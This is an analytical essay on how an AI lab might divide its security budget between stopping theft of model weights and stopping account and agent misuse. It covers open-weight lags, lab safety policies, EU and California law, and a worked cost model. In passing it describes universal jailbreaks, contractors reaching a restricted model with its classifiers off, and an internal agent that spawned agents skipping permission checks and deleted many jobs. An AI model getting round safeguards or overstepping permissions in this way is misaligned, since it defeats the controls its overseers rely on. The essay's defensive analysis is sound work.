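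|---|---|---|
| 2 months (Kimi K3.1 Pro on its release day) | None | 5 months |
| 4 months (Epoch AI's general average) | 1 month | 7 months |
| 6.5 months (Epoch AI's hacking index) | 3.5 months | 9.5 months |
| 8 months (CAISI on DeepSeek V4 Pro) | 5 months | 11 months |

A lab worried about hacking should use a lag that measures how far open-weight models trail the frontier at hacking. By the general average, stealing a model after its release gives a thief almost no lead over open-weight models, but by the hacking index it gives a lead of more than three months. The Changsha group's agents found over a dozen possible flaws in security products in a single month, so a thief with a much better model could do real damage in three.

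Some models never go on sale, so the lag has to be measured from another date, such as the announcement. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it only to selected partners. Zhipu published GLM 5.3 about five months later, and Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*, reports that Anthropic found it close to Mythos Preview at building attacks. A thief who took Mythos Preview on the day of the announcement and spent a month on setup would have had about four months before a similar model was freely available. A theft before the announcement would have given the thief more time.

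The formula assumes the advantage ends suddenly, but it shrinks gradually as open models get closer. Old weights also keep some value after the period ends. A thief could use them to look for ways round a model's refusals without the lab noticing, then try those methods on the lab's newer models. The weights might also reveal something about how the lab builds its models. But if open models have caught up, guarding the old weights does much less to prevent misuse than guarding an unreleased model.

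### "It's available anyway"

Some people argue that guarding a model is wasted effort because attackers can get an open-weight one anyway. This argument depends on several assumptions, each more plausible for some models and attackers than for others.

The argument that open-weight models make it less useful to guard a lab's own model assumes that the open model is as good as the guarded one. This is false for a lab's newest model until open-weight models catch up, and a small advantage can be decisive. For example, GPT-6 Astra broke into the AISI network that GPT-5.6 Sol could never break into. However, most criminals may not need the best model. In Anthropic's own cases, attackers broke into companies within hours using its less capable models, and Saxe similarly argues that GLM 5.2 could help criminals at many stages of their work. The argument is therefore convincing for ordinary extortion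 and fraud, but not for attacks on well-defended networks.

The adjustment also assumes that attackers can use an open-weight model as easily as the lab's. This is roughly true of a state or a rich gang, but less true of an amateur, who would need either an expensive private server or a hosted one, which again carries the risk of a ban. But open-weight models are getting cheaper to run, and one skilled person can set up a service for many others, so a lab shouldn't rely on this obstacle for long.

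Guarding a model would prevent no harm only if everyone the lab stops switched to the free model and did just as much harm with it. Zhipu switched to another teacher model when Fable's safeguards got in its way, so some displacement is certain, but it need not be complete. If attackers responsible for 60% of the harm switch and then do 80% as much damage as before, 48% of the harm continues and the lab has prevented 52%. One objection is that the most determined attackers are both the most likely to switch and the most harmful. If those who switch were responsible for 90% of the harm, and still did 80% as much damage, 72% of it would continue. Guarding the model would still prevent 28%, which could be a lot of harm or very little, depending on the total.

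Lambert goes further and doubts that making such a model available does much damage. Lambert thinks that if the weights of Mythos had leaked in April, the world would have been "more or less fine", with more incidents but only as an acceleration of existing trends. Lambert's main evidence is the calm after GLM 5.3's release.

That evidence comes from September and October, by which time defenders had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. In April, almost none of that work had happened. Those months of preparation may partly explain the later calm, so it can't show what a leak in April would have done. AISI says more generally that the lag gives defenders time to prepare before others have the same abilities without safeguards. Theft of the weights would shorten that time.

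People also disagree about how much defenders gain from the time. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes how Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM 5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. The company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos of the safety group SaferAI calls that overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Lee's Firefox experiment partly supports Papadatos, because the attacks started from defenders' own repairs.

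The availability of open-weight models is a good reason to spend less on stopping simple fraud or guarding weights that open models have overtaken, but a poor reason to leave a new model unguarded, especially if it is unreleased.

Developers of open models can use the argument too. Zhipu could say that publishing GLM 5.3 did little harm because similar abilities were already on sale in America, and an American lab could then relax its safeguards because GLM 5.3 is free. The small increases that Bengio and colleagues warned about could add up this way. To notice the total, a lab can compare against a fixed baseline, such as the best model anyone could download a year ago, as well as the up-to-date one.

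## Weighing the arguments for putting one route first

A lab can prevent less harm on either route when free models are available, but it still has to decide where its next security engineer should work. Some people would protect the weights first. There are also reasons to start with account misuse, and a third view is that the choice depends on the model.

### Weights first

Sella Nevo and Dan Lahav, who co-wrote RAND's study of weight security, explained their concerns to VentureBeat in late 2023. Nevo wasn't worried about the models of that time, but thought it plausible that within two years models would matter to national security, for example because someone could use one to develop a biological weapon. Nevo also thought companies weren't on track to protect them. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's security chief, said he spent almost half his time protecting the single file that held Claude's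 weights.

The forecast was about right for hacking, since the GTG-1002 group used Claude for espionage in September 2025. It was too early for biology, because Anthropic says its 2025 models were still far from giving a sophisticated user meaningful help. But the argument holds even if the dates are wrong. A lab can add a classifier to a model that is already on sale, while the new buildings, chips and staff vetting needed to protect weights take years. A lab that waits until theft is clearly dangerous will be unprotected when it happens. This lead time is probably the best reason to start early on weights, even if account misuse does more harm today.

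Two former US officials think the labs are already late in improving their security. Brianna Rosen told the *Financial Times* that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was fully at SL3, and said that she and others had been warning about this for years. Rosen also wants the government to give the labs classified threat assessments and specialist help, Mehta reports. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, considers the labs' cybersecurity spending too low for the risks they describe, according to Faisal. She thinks the government should require them to do more.

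Neuberger's complaint is hard to check from outside without detailed security budgets. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that labs have been recruiting from US intelligence, and OpenAI has reportedly hired from the CIA. But a few experienced counterintelligence staff cost far less than an isolated network, so the hiring doesn't refute her. Neither she nor Rosen compared weight theft with account misuse in these remarks. Their remarks support spending more on protecting weights, but not taking the money from safeguards against misuse.

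To prioritize protecting weights, a lab has to believe that theft is worse than agent misuse in a way that should affect its budget. The usual reasons are that theft is irreversible, removes every safeguard at once, and helps the most dangerous adversaries.

Nobody can recall a stolen copy of a model, but the victims of account misuse can't undo their losses either. Open models eventually catch up with a stolen one, so permanently losing control of a model does the most damage when the thief can turn a few months' use into a lasting advantage. The obvious example is a model that can do AI research, which the thief could use to build the next model.

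Harjas (2026) bases a policy on that example in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*. If China stole an automated AI researcher, America would lose its lead just when its labs needed the extra time to make the technology safe. Harjas concludes that America shouldn't let its labs push the frontier until they can withstand attacks by states. But Chinese labs would keep working during the pause, so America could lose the same lead without any theft. As evidence of weak security, Harjas cites the Hacktron team, which took over two OpenAI employees' accounts, but that is still some way from copying the weights.

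A shortage of computers wouldn't protect the lab much in this scenario. If the stolen model cost as little to run as Kimi K3, one $27,800-a-month machine could handle 40 requests at a time. Running 10,000 copies at once would then take 250 machines and cost about $7 million a month. Training a successor would cost much more, but a state could easily afford to run the copies as researchers.

The claim about safeguards is also true, but a lab can lose most of them without a theft. A *universal jailbreak* is a single method that gets a model to answer almost any forbidden request. Anyone who learns one has something close to an unguarded model until the lab notices and blocks the method.

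The most dangerous adversaries are also the ones a lab has the least chance of stopping. A lab can't judge from the size of a threat how much of it the next million dollars would remove. If that money would barely slow a spy service but would stop half of the lab's criminal users, the criminals could be the better target even though the spies are more dangerous.

### Accounts first

It is harder to find anyone who would put account misuse first for every model. The nearest thing to a published argument comes from Anthropic and concerns biological and chemical weapons. In May 2025 the company narrowed its *ASL-3* security standard, the protections it applies to models that might help people make such weapons. It stopped requiring protection against sophisticated insiders, including those working for a state.

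According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the weapons scenarios that concerned the company at this level involved large numbers of people with access to an unguarded model, and a universal jailbreak was more likely than a theft to give them that access. Anthropic judged that the relatively few employees who might be able to steal the model didn't significantly affect the risk.

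This argument holds only if the number of people with access matters more than who they are. Suppose a jailbreak gives 100,000 people an unguarded model for a month, and each has a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a catastrophe with it. The total risk is about 0.8% (100,000 × 0.000001 ÷ 12). Suppose instead that an insider sells the weights to ten committed people, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance per year. The risk from this group is about 1% in the first year, and it continues in the second. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how a few buyers can be as dangerous as a large crowd of curious users. An insider could also publish the weights, which would give the crowd access too.

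A broader argument for putting accounts first is that misuse is already happening. The break-ins described in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) had real victims, and a lab that stops such a group prevents losses immediately. The objection is that misuse gets attention partly because it is easier to see. A lab has thousands of records about its customers but may have none about a spy service that took its weights, so it would tend to put too much effort into accounts if it relied only on its own case files.

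More people can also misuse an account than can steal model weights. This argument is stronger than it was in 2023, because Anthropic has concluded, as CyberScoop reported, that AI has removed the skill advantage state hackers had over lone criminals. But many of the people who could misuse an account want help with fraud or simple malware, and a free model may work just as well for that.

The last reason for putting misuse first is that a lab can improve a classifier or tighten its identity checks within a budget year, while full protection against a leading state may be impossible at any price it can afford. That doesn't justify neglecting weights, because much weight security is aimed at gangs, industrial spies and disgruntled staff, and a lab can stop most of them even if it can't stop a state. Quick gains against account misuse can also be smaller than they look. Zhipu, for example,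 gave up on Fable and learned hacking from other models instead.

### In proportion to the model

Miles Brundage, who had worked on policy at OpenAI, wrote *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* in early 2025, after leaving the company. The essay argues against people he half-jokingly calls "security doomers", who think that labs can't keep a determined state out of their systems, or that trying would slow research too much to be worthwhile. He concedes a good deal to them.

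Brundage thinks the main drawback of security is that it slows a lab down. If fewer employees can access the weights, fewer can contribute to some projects, and if a lab divides up its knowledge, fewer people look at each problem. Some traditional methods won't work at all. For example, American labs can't require a security clearance for everyone, because many of their essential researchers aren't citizens. He thinks a company only a few months ahead couldn't sustain a measure that halved its pace of research or drove those researchers to a competitor.

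How much a lab can slow down without falling behind depends on its lead. A lab that is four months ahead and drops to half speed will lose its lead in eight months if its rival keeps going as before. At 90% of its former speed, the lead would last 40 months. So the pessimists are right that doing everything at once would slow a lab too much, but a lab with a lead still has room for quite a lot of security work.

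Brundage would focus on protecting the weights of the most capable models. The files are enormous, and almost nobody needs direct access to them, even inside the company. A lab can let people use a model through a narrow, well-understood channel while making the file very hard to remove. He would put less effort into protecting research ideas because they leak so easily.

He points out that people have secured valuable things before without making them useless. Certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for the identity of websites, protect private keys that would be worth billions of dollars to a thief, and billions of people rely on those keys every day. This precedent is encouraging, but AI labs have a somewhat harder task. A key is tiny and its owner can keep it in a vault and use it rarely, while a popular model has to be in the memory of many machines that handle requests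 from the public all day.

Brundage also wants companies and governments to share the cost, with two priorities. One is *confidential computing*, which keeps data encrypted or hidden from the machine's operator even during use. In early 2025 it couldn't yet handle the largest models, but governments could speed up its development by funding research and giving chip makers tax credits. The other is a set of free, well-documented designs that let staff use and retrain a model without being able to copy it. The usual argument for public research money applies here, because every lab needs roughly the same designs and none would recover the full value of inventing them for the others.

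If several labs use the same design, they share its flaws, and a spy service that found a flaw could try to exploit it at all of them. But five labs and a government can pay for much more testing than one lab can. For a company with a small security team, a shared design is probably safer than a private one because more people test it.

Protecting each model in proportion to what it can do seems the best of the three approaches, but it requires the lab to know how capable the model is, which is becoming difficult. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic was less confident than before in its risk assessment of an internal model, because the company's most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

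A lab may also be tempted to change its definition of a dangerous model once it has built one that fits. thezvi expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, Anthropic or any other leading lab will change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He expects the labs to be sensible in the opposite case and treat an obviously risky model as over the threshold even if it technically isn't. He objects that a commitment is worth little unless the company accepts some sacrifice to keep it when it becomes inconvenient.

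The different lead times are another difficulty. Brundage imagines a knob that a lab can turn from convenience towards security as a model becomes more sensitive. This is fairly realistic for account safeguards, but a lab can tighten its weight protection only as far as its installed equipment allows. It should therefore match its account safeguards to the models it is selling now, and its weight protection to the models it expects to have when the building work is finished.

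### What the companies have promised

The three largest American labs have each published a policy that ties protection to what a model can do. Google's policy comes from its AI lab, Google DeepMind. The dates in this table matter because the policies change often. Anthropic alone put five versions into effect between February and July 2026.

| Policy | Weight theft | Account misuse |
|---|---|---|
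| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, July 2026 | Keep at least the existing ASL-3 security controls; for stronger models, recommend about SL4 to the whole industry | Keep classifiers at least as robust as its first generation, controls on trusted users, and continual tests for jailbreaks |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Strong security controls once a model reaches "High" capability | Safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before a High model goes on sale |
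| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 | Recommend about SL2 for models that greatly help with weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for those that speed up AI research, SL4 for those that could automate it | A written case, which senior staff review before general release, that the safeguards are adequate |

Google DeepMind's security levels follow the proportional approach closely. The company recommends more protection against theft for a model that automates research than for one that helps with cyberattacks. This makes sense if stolen weights would mainly go to states, which already have hackers but don't have researchers who can work without rest.

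OpenAI has a second threshold, "Critical", for abilities that could create a new kind of threat. In the April 2025 version, it said it would halt development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was slowing the launch of GPT-6 Astra because it couldn't rule out Critical hacking abilities. Astra later broke into the hardest network the UK AI Security Institute had built, so the caution was justified.

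Anthropic's policy is the most explicit about what the company will do alone. Since version 3, it has listed the company's own plans separately from its recommendations for the whole industry. For a model that could replace the rare experts needed to design a new biological weapon, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses. The SL4 target is among the industry recommendations, where Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong case that even well-funded groups couldn't cause a catastrophe through the service or with stolen weights.

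The gap is wider for a model that could automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that the industry protect such a model from teams backed by the most capable states, and from its own staff, including the chief executive. Anthropic itself plans to complete several "moonshot" security research projects, to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for threats, and to make its internal testers better at finding jailbreaks than the outsiders in its bug-hunting programme. These are useful, but a lab could do all of them and still be below SL4.

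Anthropic's safety policy used to promise more. Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without measures that kept the risk acceptable. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the British research centre GovAI, the first version promised a pause if Anthropic couldn't put adequate protections in place in time. Version 3.4 promises a delay only in certain situations, such as when Anthropic has a clear lead in building a model that can automate research, or when all its relevant competitors have strong protections and Anthropic doesn't.

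Anthropic explains the change as a collective action problem. It argues that if it paused while less careful developers continued, they would set the pace and the world might be less safe. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by one of its staff, predicted that the move away from hard commitments would upset some people. It also pointed out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy if other developers made no similar promises.

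For weight theft, there is some force to the argument that one lab's security does little good if other labs remain easy to rob. Suppose two labs have equally good models and each has a 30% chance of losing its weights this year. The chance that a thief gets at least one copy is 51%. If one lab cuts its risk to 5% and nothing else changes, that chance falls to about 34%. But if thieves turn to the weaker lab and raise its risk to 45%, the overall chance is about 48%, so the careful lab has done very little to protect the public. If both labs cut their risk to 5%, the overall chance falls to about 10%.

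The same example shows why a lab shouldn't use its rivals as an excuse. The careful lab has still protected its own property, and when it has the only model of its kind, a thief can't steal an equivalent from another lab. Anthropic's promise to delay when it is clearly ahead partly addresses that case, but it would be more convincing if the company also committed to a date for SL4.

Anthropic's policy also has no threshold for hacking, which OpenAI and Google DeepMind both include in their policies. Anthropic's thresholds cover biological and chemical weapons, AI systems that sabotage their developers or governments, and automated research. thezvi understands the reasoning that hacking may not be catastrophic enough by itself, but thinks a lab has to deal with it in practice. Much of the account misuse that Anthropic reports is hacking. A manager who based the budget on the policy alone would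 find no threshold for it, although Anthropic does run cyber classifiers.

### Did Anthropic meet its own standard?

The May 2025 change to ASL-3 led to a public argument about who counts as a sophisticated insider. The policy defined one as someone who has continuing access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. Anthropic runs its models in data centres owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A critic argued online that executives and managers at those companies could reach the machines, and that a moderately skilled team with unlimited physical access could extract the weights.

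If these people are sophisticated insiders, the standard excludes far more people than a reader would guess, including senior staff at Anthropic's competitors. If they aren't, Anthropic had promised to be highly protected against them, but the critic thought it probably wasn't.

An Anthropic employee replied that the term was meant for people with authorised access to the weights, but couldn't explain why the policy was worded more broadly. The employee had the impression that Anthropic did meet the standard, including against data-centre staff without such access, but hadn't seen every detail of how the company vetted its partners. Another participant pointed to Amazon's Nitro system, whose design gives Amazon's own operators no way to read customers' data. The security firm NCC Group had reviewed the system and found no gaps in that claim.

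The review is good evidence that a manager who tried to log in would fail. It is weaker evidence that the system would withstand a team that opened the machine and attacked the chips. The SL5 draft's warning that chip makers' guarantees don't cover physical attacks supports the critic on this point. But such a team would have to work unnoticed in a guarded building, probably with help from the company's leadership. Outsiders can't settle whether Anthropic broke its promise, but the critic was right that the definition was too loose to test it.

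A similar argument would be harder to have under Version 3.4. For its own plan, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve ASL-3 protections, which it summarises as including "a number of noteworthy security controls". It says a fixed list of controls is too rigid for future models and prefers to argue that the overall risk is low. This approach may improve security, since a lab can drop a control that no longer helps. But it also gives outsiders less to check, so a lab that chooses it should at least name the attackers it expects to stop.

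### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act applies extra duties to the developers of the most capable general models. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet them, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all signed it. The code covers both routes. Signatories must specify which attackers their security should stop, including insiders and outside groups that don't work for a government, and put suitable protections in place. They must also assess risks, including hacking, and apply safeguards against misuse, which can include filtering requests and answers or limiting access to vetted users.

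The code's security commitment doesn't apply to models less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, which fits the argument about open-weight models. If thieves take the weights of a covered model, the developer has five days after learning of the theft to send the authorities a first report.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mostly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and how they secure unreleased weights, but the law sets no minimum standard for either. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An extortion crew that costs its victims $6 million a year falls far below that threshold.

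SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents. A theft of weights counts only if it results in death or injury, so a company could lose its best model to a spy service and have no duty to report it under that heading. In a June policy paper, Anthropic (2026) proposed counting any unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights. That would be a clear improvement, because the police or another lab could act on an early report, and by the time somebody has died it may be too late to trace the copy.

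A lab could comply with both the EU code and SB 53 and still divide its budget badly. The EU code requires it to work on both routes and SB 53 requires it to explain its approach, but neither specifies how much to spend on each route.

### One set of weights, several kinds of customer

With *tiered access*, a lab offers different customers different versions of a model. Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5 before its release showed a meaningful leap in hacking ability. According to ai.rud.is, the company held back general release and started Project Glasswing, in which partners use its models to secure critical software. It then sold the model to the public as Fable 5, which has the same weights as Mythos 5 but has classifiers that block more kinds of request. Mythos 5 remained available by invitation only.

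| Model | Who can use it | Main limit on misuse | What a thief would get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | The public | Broad blocking classifiers | The full model |
| Mythos 5 | Invited customers | Choice of customers, with fewer requests blocked | The same full model |
| Model 2 | Anthropic's staff | No outside accounts | A somewhat stronger model |

Tiered access is a sensible way to reduce account misuse. A hospital's security team can get help that Anthropic would refuse to a stranger, and the stranger can still use the model to write a program. But someone who stole the weights from a machine serving Fable 5 would also have Mythos 5, without needing an invitation from Anthropic to use it.

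A lab can't give the public version weaker protection against theft just because it is safer to use. If anything, the public version is more exposed, because it runs on more machines. Suppose 1,000 machines serve Fable 5 and 20 serve Mythos 5. All 1,020 hold the same weights in memory, and closing the invited tier would remove only 20 of them. Inviting fewer customers reduces misuse but hardly changes the risk of theft.

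The tiers also depend on good account security. In the case The Next Web described, contractors used an improperly obtained key to reach Mythos Preview, a restricted model, with its biological classifiers off, and didn't need the weights. A lab with an invited tier should protect those few accounts much more heavily than ordinary ones, for example by accepting requests only from machines the customer has registered.

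Model 2 is the simplest case. Axios reports that Anthropic had no plans to release it, so no outside customer can misuse it through an account. The remaining risks are theft and misuse by people with internal access, and nearly all the security money for that model should go to preventing them.

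## Dividing the budget: a procedure with a worked example

To divide its budget, a lab has to estimate how much harm theft and account misuse would each cause in a year, and how much of that harm a little more spending on each would prevent.

### A rule from security economics

Gordon and Loeb, in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, studied the simpler problem of how much a company should spend to protect one set of information. The company starts with an expected loss, which Maryland Smith Research (2026) defines as the probability of a successful attack multiplied by the damage it would do. Each extra dollar of security lowers that probability, but usually by less than the dollar before. *Investing in Cybersecurity* explains that the company should keep spending until the last dollar prevents one dollar of expected loss.

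For two broad classes of curve relating spending to risk, the best amount to spend on security is never more than 1/e of the expected loss, or about 37%. A company that expects to lose $10 million should spend at most about $3.7 million. Mathematicians later extended the result to many other curves, but for some curves the best amount can approach the whole expected loss.

Gordon and Loeb also found that a company shouldn't automatically spend most on its most vulnerable information, because that information may cost too much to protect. Likewise, a lab's weights may be very vulnerable to a spy service, but the next million dollars might still do more good elsewhere.

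An AI lab has to change the rule in two ways. First, the usual calculation covers only the company's own losses, but the lab should also count harm to outsiders. Brundage points out that a hacked company may lose nothing if the public never finds out, even though its users and national security suffer. Second, the lab has to protect two routes with one budget. If the total is fixed, it should move money between them until the last dollar spent on each prevents the same amount of harm.

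### The steps

1. List the likely attackers, separately for theft and for accounts.
2. For each, estimate the attempts per year, the share that succeed and the harm from each success, and multiply the three.
3. Subtract the harm those attackers would do anyway with a free model or a competitor's.
4. Pay for the controls that protect against both theft and account misuse.
5. Spend each remaining unit where it prevents the most harm.
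6. Repeat the estimates whenever the lab has a new model or somebody publishes a much better open one.

### Listing the attackers

The lab can start the account side of its list with its own cases and those that other companies publish. Anthropic's September report groups misuse into seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation. The lab can use RAND's five grades of attacker for the theft side. RAND's study excluded misuse of legitimate access, so a lab that relies on that scale alone will have nothing on the account side.

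Some thieves may want something other than the model. According to Mehta, US officials revealed that OpenAI and Anthropic had both developed software that can break certain encryption standards. A spy service might want that software as much as the weights, and could probably copy it much faster.

The next table is an invented list for a hypothetical lab. One unit of loss is worth the same as one unit of budget. The last column includes only the harm that attackers couldn't do with an open-weight model.

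| Attacker (all figures invented) | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Loss per success | Expected loss | Left after the discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State stealing weights | 1 | 30% | 500 | 150 | 150 |
| Gang stealing weights | 4 | 10% | 75 | 30 | 10 |
| Insider stealing weights | 1 in 5 years | 50% | 200 | 20 | 20 |
| **All theft** | | | | **200** | **180** |
| Fraudsters with accounts | 10,000 | 50% | 0.004 | 20 | 0 |
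| Extortion crews with accounts | 100 | 50% | 1 | 50 | 15 |
| Spies with accounts | 20 | 50% | 2 | 20 | 15 |
| Weapon builders with accounts | 1 in 100 years | 1% | 100,000 | 10 | 10 |
| **All account misuse** | | | | **100** | **40** |

The discount is largest for fraud, and also large for extortion and for gangs that steal weights, because free models can already do much of that work.

Rescorla thinks society has to concentrate on the effects of misuse, because sophisticated users can always turn to open models. For a lab, that suggests considering spending outside weight protection and misuse prevention. If a unit spent on helping hospitals and software maintainers repair their systems prevents more harm than a unit spent on another classifier, the lab should fund the repairs, which also protect against attackers who use another developer's model.

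### Controls that protect both routes

Some controls make both theft and account misuse harder, so the lab should consider them before it divides the rest of the money.

Staff vetting is one of them. An employee who can copy the weights may also be able to issue API keys or turn off a classifier. Vetting has to cover contractors too. The Next Web reports that many of the outside firms that supply raters for Anthropic's models couldn't have screened out even the attackers in the lower of Anthropic's two weapons-risk categories.

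Key management covers every secret that grants access, including customers' API keys, staff logins and the passwords that programs use with each other. ai.rud.is lists ten controls that Anthropic uses to protect its weights. Several would work just as well for the staff who manage customer accounts and safeguards, such as physical security keys, approval of each device, and a rule that people with powerful cloud accounts log in again every hour, which limits the use of a stolen session to an hour. Others, such as limits on outgoing data and two-person approval for access to the weights, do little against account misuse. Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten without saying which six, so outsiders can't tell how well most of them work.

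Logging helps against both weight theft and agent misuse because investigators need a record of what happened in either case. In one accident at Anthropic, an employee whose AI use was not logged gave an agent an open-ended task on computers with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused the agent to start other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. People noticed only because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this. An attacker with that employee's login could have looked for a path to the weights or run agents against outside targets, and that activity would not have been logged either.

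One team can also handle incident response for both weight theft and agent misuse. It needs to be able to cancel keys, disconnect machines, preserve evidence and warn victims at any hour. It also needs a plan for after weights are stolen, when it can no longer cut off access. RAND considers such planning important, although its study didn't cover it.

Shared controls can also fail on both routes at once. An intruder who reaches the central logs can read customers' conversations and see where the monitoring is weak. The lab should therefore guard its logging system almost as carefully as the weights, and make sure no single setting can disable both a safeguard and the record of what it would have caught.

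### Splitting the remaining 100 units

After paying for the shared controls, the invented lab has 100 units left. It spends *x* on protecting weights and *y* on preventing account misuse. Its analysts estimate the remaining expected loss as

200·exp(−x/40) + 100·exp(−y/20)

The 200 and 100 are the totals from the table before the discount. The exponential terms give the share of each loss that remains after the spending. With these invented figures, each 28 units spent on weights halves the loss from theft, and each 14 units spent on accounts halves the loss from misuse.

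If the lab starts with an even split of 50 and 50, one more unit spent on weights would prevent about 1.4 units of loss, while one more on accounts would prevent only 0.4. The lab should therefore move money from accounts to weights. When it spends x on weights and y on accounts, the next unit prevents 5·exp(−x/40) units of loss on weights and 5·exp(−y/20) on accounts. These are equal when x/40 = y/20, so weights should get twice as much as accounts.

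The best split is therefore about 67 and 33, which leaves an expected loss of 56.7, compared with 65.5 for the even split. The lab doesn't need to hit it exactly, because anything from 60 and 40 to 75 and 25 leaves a loss below 60. Time spent arguing over two or three units would be better spent checking the figures of 200 and 100.

The next table repeats the calculation with different losses. The last column shows how much would be worth spending in total if the budget were not fixed. At that total, the last unit spent on each route prevents exactly one unit of loss.

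| Case (all figures invented) | Loss from theft | Loss from accounts | Best split of 100 | Loss that remains | Total worth spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No discount for open models | 200 | 100 | 67 / 33 | 56.7 | 97 |
| Discount for open models | 180 | 40 | 77.5 / 22.5 | 38.9 | 74 |
| Open models closer behind | 60 | 40 | 63 / 37 | 18.7 | 30 |
| No discount, 10% more theft attempts | 220 | 100 | 68 / 32 | 60.4 | 100 |

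When the lab accounts for open models, the share for weights rises from 67 to 77.5 units, because the discount lowers the figure for account misuse more than the figure for theft.

In the third case, the capability lag has shrunk, so a thief has less time before anyone can download an equally good model. The loss from theft falls to 60. The loss from accounts stays at 40, assuming open models had already replaced most of the account misuse they could. The best split moves back to 63 and 37. Better open models can therefore shift the budget in either direction, depending on which loss they reduce more.

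They have a bigger effect on the total. When open models are close behind, the invented lab should spend only about 30 units, 16 on weights and 14 on accounts. A lab that adjusts only the split would keep spending more than three times what the remaining harm justifies. But the lab should be careful about cutting weight security that fast, because the calculation covers one model in one year, while buildings and staff vetting also protect the next model, which may be well ahead of the open ones.

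The lab can use the same formula to test a shared control. If the control costs 10 units, 90 remain, and the best split is 60 and 30. The expected loss then rises from 56.7 to 66.9, before counting the losses the control prevents. The control is worth buying if it cuts both losses by more than about 15%. Good logging might well do that at first, but a fifth improvement to it probably won't.

The hardest figures to estimate are the 40 and 20 in the formula, which set how quickly spending reduces the losses. For accounts, the lab can compare red-team results before and after an improvement. If 14 units of work cut the testers' success rate from 40% to 20%, a value of 20 is about right. For weights, the lab can use penetration tests and expert opinion, but it has few real attacks to check them against. The split doesn't depend heavily on the theft figure, though. If weights were harder to protect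 and the 40 should have been 60, the best split would be 69 and 31. The remaining loss would be much higher, about 85, but moving money between the routes wouldn't reduce it.

### When attackers move from accounts to theft

The formula treats the two losses as separate, but attackers can switch between misusing agents and stealing weights. According to ai.rud.is's account of Anthropic's August report, the company expects theft to become more attractive as other ways of using its models without safeguards get harder.

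The reasoning is sound but applies to few attackers. A fraudster can't break into a data centre, and a company like Zhipu can switch to a less guarded model. States are the most likely to turn to theft, and they account for most of the loss from theft in the table's invented figures.

If theft attempts rise by 10%, the loss from theft goes from 200 to 220 and the best split becomes about 68 and 32. The expected loss rises from 56.7 to 60.4. Keeping the old split would give the same expected loss to one decimal place, so the lab gains almost nothing by moving the extra unit. Even if theft attempts doubled, the best split would be only 76 and 24.

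Those figures are based on a rise in theft attempts that doesn't depend on the lab's own spending. Attempts might instead climb gradually towards 10% as the lab makes accounts harder to misuse. Each unit spent on accounts would then prevent slightly less harm than it seems to, because some of the attackers it stops would try to steal the weights instead. The best split is still about 68 and 32.

Displacement is therefore a poor reason to neglect accounts. In the starting case, the 33 units spent on accounts prevent 81 units of loss, while theft still causes 38. Theft attempts would have to more than triple before the added loss from theft exceeded the loss prevented.

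It is a better reason to look at the total budget. In models where the attacker also decides how much effort to make, the best defence can cost substantially more than the simple model suggests. Anthropic gives two other reasons to expect theft to get harder to stop. Its AI models run on a growing number of machines at providers whose security varies, and the models are improving faster than defences. Both would raise the chance that an attempt succeeds, even if no attackers switched from accounts to theft.

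### Rechecking at each release

Maryland Smith Research notes that the Gordon-Loeb model is static, but a company can keep updating its estimates of the probability of attack, the potential loss and the effect of its spending. For an AI lab, a new AI model can change all three within a day.

The lab should do the first check before its own staff start using the model, because the weights are worth stealing as soon as they exist. Anthropic now reviews models at this stage, and thezvi reports that the company first made Model 2 available only in parts of the company with better controls. This early review is much shorter than the one before a public release, and most of its evidence comes from earlier versions of the model. The lab can use it to decide who may use the model next week but needs more evidence to set a year's budget, so it should repeat the estimates before it sells the model.

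If the tests are inconclusive, the lab can assume the more dangerous answer and correct it later. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It hadn't established that the model needed the stronger ASL-3 protections, but it couldn't rule that out, so it applied both the safeguards against universal jailbreaks and the security for the weights.

A recheck should also free some money. RAND says securing particular copies of a model no longer has any value once its weights are public, and an old closed model needs much less protection once freely available models have overtaken it. The lab could then use the isolated machines that held obsolete models to protect its latest one.

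### States and all-or-nothing protection

The formula's smooth curve assumes that every unit spent on protecting weights helps a little. That is roughly right against criminals, but protection against a capable state may come in large steps, because a network with one forgotten internet connection isn't isolated, however much the lab spent on the rest.

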